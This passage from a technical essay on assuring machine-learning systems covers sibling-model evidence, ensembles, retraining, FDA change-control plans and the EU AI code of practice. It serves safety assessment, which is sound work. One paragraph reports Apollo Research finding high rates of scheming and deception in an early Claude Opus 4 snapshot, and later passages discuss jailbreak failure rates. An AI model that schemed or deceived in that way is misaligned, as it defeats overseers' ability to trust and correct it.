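If the fielded model's own test doesn't support the low-sun claim, the developer can't keep the claim as it stands. The developer can train another model or replace the claim with "the warning system ignores the classifier when the sun is low" and support it with evidence about the cut-off program. That evidence can follow DO-178C, since the cut-off is ordinary code and developers can write down a requirement for it. If the developer replaces the claim, the top claim has to exclude low sun from the stated conditions, and the safety assessment has to consider what the crew will do without the classifier.

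### An assessor's checks

The following checks apply to any safety case that includes a variance report.

1. Find the subject of each claim. If it is "the classifier" or "the installed model", the supporting evidence should include tests of that exact weights file.
2. Delete the variance report and see which claims lose their support. If a claim about the fielded model's error rate is among them, the developer has used the report in place of a direct test.
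3. Where the developer has used siblings to tighten a bound, recalculate it without them and check the run log for exchangeability. If the model passes only with their help, ask for more test images.
4. Ask whether the training data varied between the runs or only the seed.
5. Read the data-collection and labelling records separately. Agreement between siblings does not replace them.
6. Give the scoring script a set of answers with a known number of mistakes and see whether it finds them all.
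7. Check what the DO-178C evidence covers. It can support claims about the code that runs the network, but a software level implies no error rate for the weights.
8. Look for conditions in which the siblings differ widely, and make sure that the fielded model has its own test in each of them.

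## Deciding again when the model is retrained, replaced or used in an ensemble

Approval of the runway classifier would cover one file of weights inside one warning system. The developer may later change the software around the weights, install several siblings together, or train a new version on another year of images. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what changed. The table starts with changes that leave the weights unchanged and ends with a completely new system.

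| What changed | What the old results still offer | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or software around the same weights | Direct evidence about the weights | Tests of the complete system |
| Several siblings now answer together | Limits on the combined error | A test of the combined answers |
| Further training from the same weights | A list of weaknesses to check | New tests of every property that the training could affect |
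| New seed, same training data | A prediction interval | A full test of the new weights |
| New training data | A prediction interval that is probably too narrow | A full test, and a check that the test images still match service |
| A new design believed to be better | A starting point, if the belief is justified | Reasons for the belief, and a full test |

### The same weights in a different system

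In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic had explained how such safeguards worked when it released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries to Fable 5 on some topics, including some in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes the request was harmless.

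A Fable 5 user could therefore get an answer from either of two sets of weights, depending on where the router sends the request. Tests of the shared weights show what the underlying model can do, and they apply to both products. They don't show how often Fable 5 gives a dangerous answer, because that also depends on how many dangerous requests the router misses. A good result for Fable 5 doesn't transfer to Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards that may have produced it. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 or adjusted the router, it would have to test Fable 5 again even if the main model's weights hadn't changed.

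The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that can do many different tasks, and it calls for evidence at both levels. Under the code, developers report the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. They also normally give outside evaluators access to both the version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards.

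The runway classifier has a simpler version of the same problem. If the developer adds the program that switches the classifier off in low sun, its weights still misclassify 4.5% of low-sun images, but the warning system no longer uses those answers. Anyone who later removes the program has to address that error rate again.

### Several siblings answering together

If the developer installs three runway networks trained with different seeds and lets the majority decide, the networks and the voting rule together form one fixed classifier, called an ensemble. Testing the ensemble's combined answers on fresh images gives evidence about the deployed product, with the same binomial bound as for a single network.

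The siblings' individual results give only a range for the combined error. A vote is wrong when at least two of the three networks are wrong. If each network makes 80 errors in 10,000 images, they make 240 between them, and each wrong vote requires at least two of those errors. The vote can therefore be wrong on as many as 120 images, or 1.2%, which breaches the 1% limit even though each network meets it. It could also be wrong on none, if no two networks fail on the same image.

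Voting normally helps, and class-wise calibration gives an idea of how much. Take the images that a share $q$ of the procedure's models call "occupied", where $q$ is at most one half. A majority vote among an odd number of siblings favours the more common answer, so its probability $v$ of calling such an image occupied is at most $q$. Under calibration, the runway really is occupied in a share $q$ of these images, and the vote's expected error is

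$$v(1-q)+(1-v)q=q+v(1-2q).$$

The vote's expected error is smallest at $v=0$, where it equals $q$, and largest at $v=q$, where it equals $2q(1-q)$, the expected error of a single model. Since $q$ is at least half of $2q(1-q)$, voting can at best halve the error. When $q$ is above one half, the same argument works with the answers swapped. In ordinary light, the vote's expected error would be between 0.4% and 0.8%.

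Calibration is less likely to hold on images taken in low sun. If glare makes every sibling model misread the same 2.5% of images, the ensemble will misread them too, because voting can't correct an error they all make.

Another option is to install two siblings and use their answer only when they agree. With the earlier figures for ordinary light, two siblings disagree on 80 of 10,000 images and are both wrong on 40. The pair would answer 9,920 times and be wrong on 0.40% of those. The safety case would then have to cover what the crew does when there is no answer, and those 80 images may be harder than average.

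If the system can keep running on one network after the others crash, individual results become direct evidence again, and each network that might be left running alone needs its own test. The spread between siblings isn't a measure of how much whole ensembles vary. Ten siblings make only three separate groups of three, which is too few to estimate the variation between ensembles precisely.

### Further training and earlier snapshots

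Developers of large language models often have outside evaluators test a model before training is finished. These evaluators receive a snapshot of the weights from one moment in training, and the developer may release a later snapshot.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes tests that the outside evaluator Apollo Research ran on an early snapshot. Apollo found high rates of scheming and deception and advised against deploying that snapshot. Anthropic attributed the findings largely to early snapshots following harmful instructions in their prompts too readily. It trained the model further to reduce this and released a later snapshot.

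Apollo tested an early snapshot, and its result was valid for those weights. Anthropic then deliberately changed the behaviour in question, so the result could not show whether the released model was safe, and a good result would have had the same limitation. Further training can also do unintended damage. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models fulfil more unsafe requests.

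Prompts that exposed a weakness in one snapshot are still worth keeping to test the next, because Chang and colleagues found that models sharing a base failed on nearly the same jailbreaks. But their models had all received the same safety training, so a developer who changes that training between snapshots should expect less overlap.

Under the European code, further training can require a new risk assessment. Measure 7.6, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists further training among the changes that may undermine a developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If a deliberate change does undermine them, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed model, but can reuse parts of the old one that are still appropriate. Reusing an analysis of who might misuse the model may be reasonable, but it is hard to justify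 reusing refusal rates measured before another round of safety training.

### Retraining under a plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses scans or monitors patients. Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

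FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance they should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

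The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same content.

The agency thus authorises changes before anyone has trained the models that will contain them. Each model must still pass its own tests on data kept separate from development. If a model misses the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. An assessor should ask how often the manufacturer tested again.

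One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies the retrained software detects stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan included no tests for it.

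In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the change, but the manufacturer has to determine the right answers by a different method from the one in the protocol, so this change also needs a new submission. The advance authorisation therefore applies only if the manufacturer makes an agreed change and follows the agreed test method.

The guidance recommends comparing each new model with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it with the latest version alone would let performance slip gradually. Suppose a runway plan allowed each release an error rate up to 0.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Starting at 0.8%, the error rate could reach 1.8% after ten releases, even though each one met the plan's limit. Applying the same margin to the original's error rate would cap every release at 0.9%.

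Repeated releases also make a test set less reliable, because a team that sees the results after each release gradually learns which changes do well on those particular images. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. The simplest way is to collect some new images for every release, which also helps the test cover new cameras and airports.

### What the spread means for a series of releases

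When the product is one frozen model, results from sibling models are indirect evidence about it. Under a change plan, the manufacturer also makes a claim about future models, so the prediction interval for one further model is directly relevant to that claim.

Suppose each retrained model has a 5% chance of breaching a limit, independently of the others. The chance that ten releases all meet the limit is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so about 40% of ten-release programmes will include a breach unless the manufacturer tests every release. If 20% of the runway procedure's models exceed the 4% limit in low sun, the chance of at least one breach in ten untested releases is 89%.

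Some plans let the manufacturer adapt a device separately for each hospital, which produces many models at once. If each of 50 local versions had the same 5% chance of breaching the limit, an average of 2.5 would breach it, and the chance of at least one breach would be 92%. A test at one hospital doesn't cover the version installed at another.

To skip these tests, a manufacturer would have to show that the procedure almost never produces a bad model, which would take far more tests than it avoided. For a 95% chance that ten releases are all good, the probability that a release breaches the limit must be at most about 0.5%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 585 siblings, all of which meet the limit, and the manufacturer would have to test each one to establish its error rate.

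Testing each release takes much less work. If a model in breach has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, and the manufacturer keeps the old version whenever a new one fails, each attempted release has at most a 0.25% chance of putting a model in breach into service ($0.05\times0.05$). Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one breach falls from 40% to about 2.5%.

New training data add variation that siblings don't reveal. In the earlier illustration, a new seed moved the true error by a standard deviation of 0.03 points and a new training set moved it by 0.05. Ten siblings would suggest that the next model typically lands about $0.03\sqrt{1+1/10}=0.031$ points from their mean. If the next model has an entirely new training set, the typical distance is

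$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2+0.03^2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{10}\right)}=0.077\text{ points}.$$

The 0.05 appears twice because the siblings' training set and the new one both differ from the average. Adding a few images to the old set would make less difference. But if the new data come from changed conditions, such as a new type of camera, the next model could differ more than this formula predicts.

The developer can get more relevant evidence by re-enacting past updates. It could train several models on the images available at the end of each past year, then test them on images from the year after. The results would reflect new data and changing conditions as well as the seed. A few years of updates would still give only a rough estimate of the spread.

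### Replacing a system with one believed to be better

When developers replace a system, they usually believe that the new one is better. In a 2020 paper that Zhao and colleagues cite, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao examined how far an assessor can rely on that belief. The paper applies conservative Bayesian inference to the old system's record and the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement.

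That confidence carries the result. Let $X$ be the old system's failure rate, $Y$ the new system's and $L$ the limit. The new system can breach the limit only if the old one does or if the new one is worse, so

$$\Pr(Y\le L)\ \ge\ \Pr(X\le L)+\Pr(Y\le X)-1.$$

An assessor who is 95% sure that the old system meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the new one is at least as good, that minimum drops to 45%.

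The 2020 paper also warns against using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one. This prior can make the conclusion too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even though it looks cautious if the new system is certainly better.

In an invented example, the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 100. Based on the old system's record, the assessor thinks it equally likely that the old system fails 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 10. The new system then handles 100 demands without a failure. A system that fails 1 time in 10 would almost never do that, so an assessor who applies the old distribution to the new system becomes 99.997% sure that it meets the limit.

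Now suppose the improvement only affected the bad case, reducing its failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50. The new system is never worse than the old one, but a bad system is still not good enough and is now harder to detect. It has a 13% chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure, so the correct confidence is only 87%.

With ordinary software, an engineer can argue that a new version is better by fixing a known fault and showing that the rest of the program is unchanged. But retraining a network from a new seed changes nearly all of its weights. If class-wise calibration held, a retrained runway model with the same error rate as its predecessor would correct about half of the predecessor's mistakes and make as many new ones. A developer who retrains to fix one scene therefore has to recheck the scenes that the old model handled correctly.

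How the developer chose the old model also matters. If it was the best of ten siblings, an exchangeable successor has only a one in eleven chance of scoring better on the same test. The fielded model's 4.5% in low sun was worse than most of its siblings' results, so a successor would probably do better. But to be approved, the successor would also have to meet the 4% limit, and judging by the ten siblings, its chance of doing so is only about 78%.

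### The European rule on similar models

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers skip part of an assessment by comparing their model with another. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

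The safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as a model helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. For each risk, the developer can compare its model with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have passed the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference well enough, which is presumed under the code if the developer made it, and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

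Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for treating the new model as "similarly safe or safer":

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

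A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk before release. Its developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the report updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models.

The benchmark condition treats a lower score as safer, which makes sense when the risk is that a capable model will help an attacker. It would need to be reversed for the runway classifier, where a lower score means more missed aircraft. It is also little help in judging tendencies such as deception, since a model can be less capable than the reference and still be more prone to do harm.

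Tendencies come under the third condition, which depends on what the developer knows, and a developer that has looked less closely will know of fewer differences. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy could behave quite differently in stress tests, so similar benchmark scores wouldn't make up for a lack of testing. The code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error.

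Multi-seed evidence could help set that margin. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a model's rate of failing to refuse jailbreaks typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its data set. Two models trained on the same data would therefore typically differ by nearly 5 points ($3.4\sqrt{2}$). A developer who assumed that its new model had the same failure rate as the reference model because both were trained the same way could easily be wrong by that much. The figure comes from small models and would have to be measured again for larger ones.

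If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer therefore needs a record of which reference it relied on for each model and risk.
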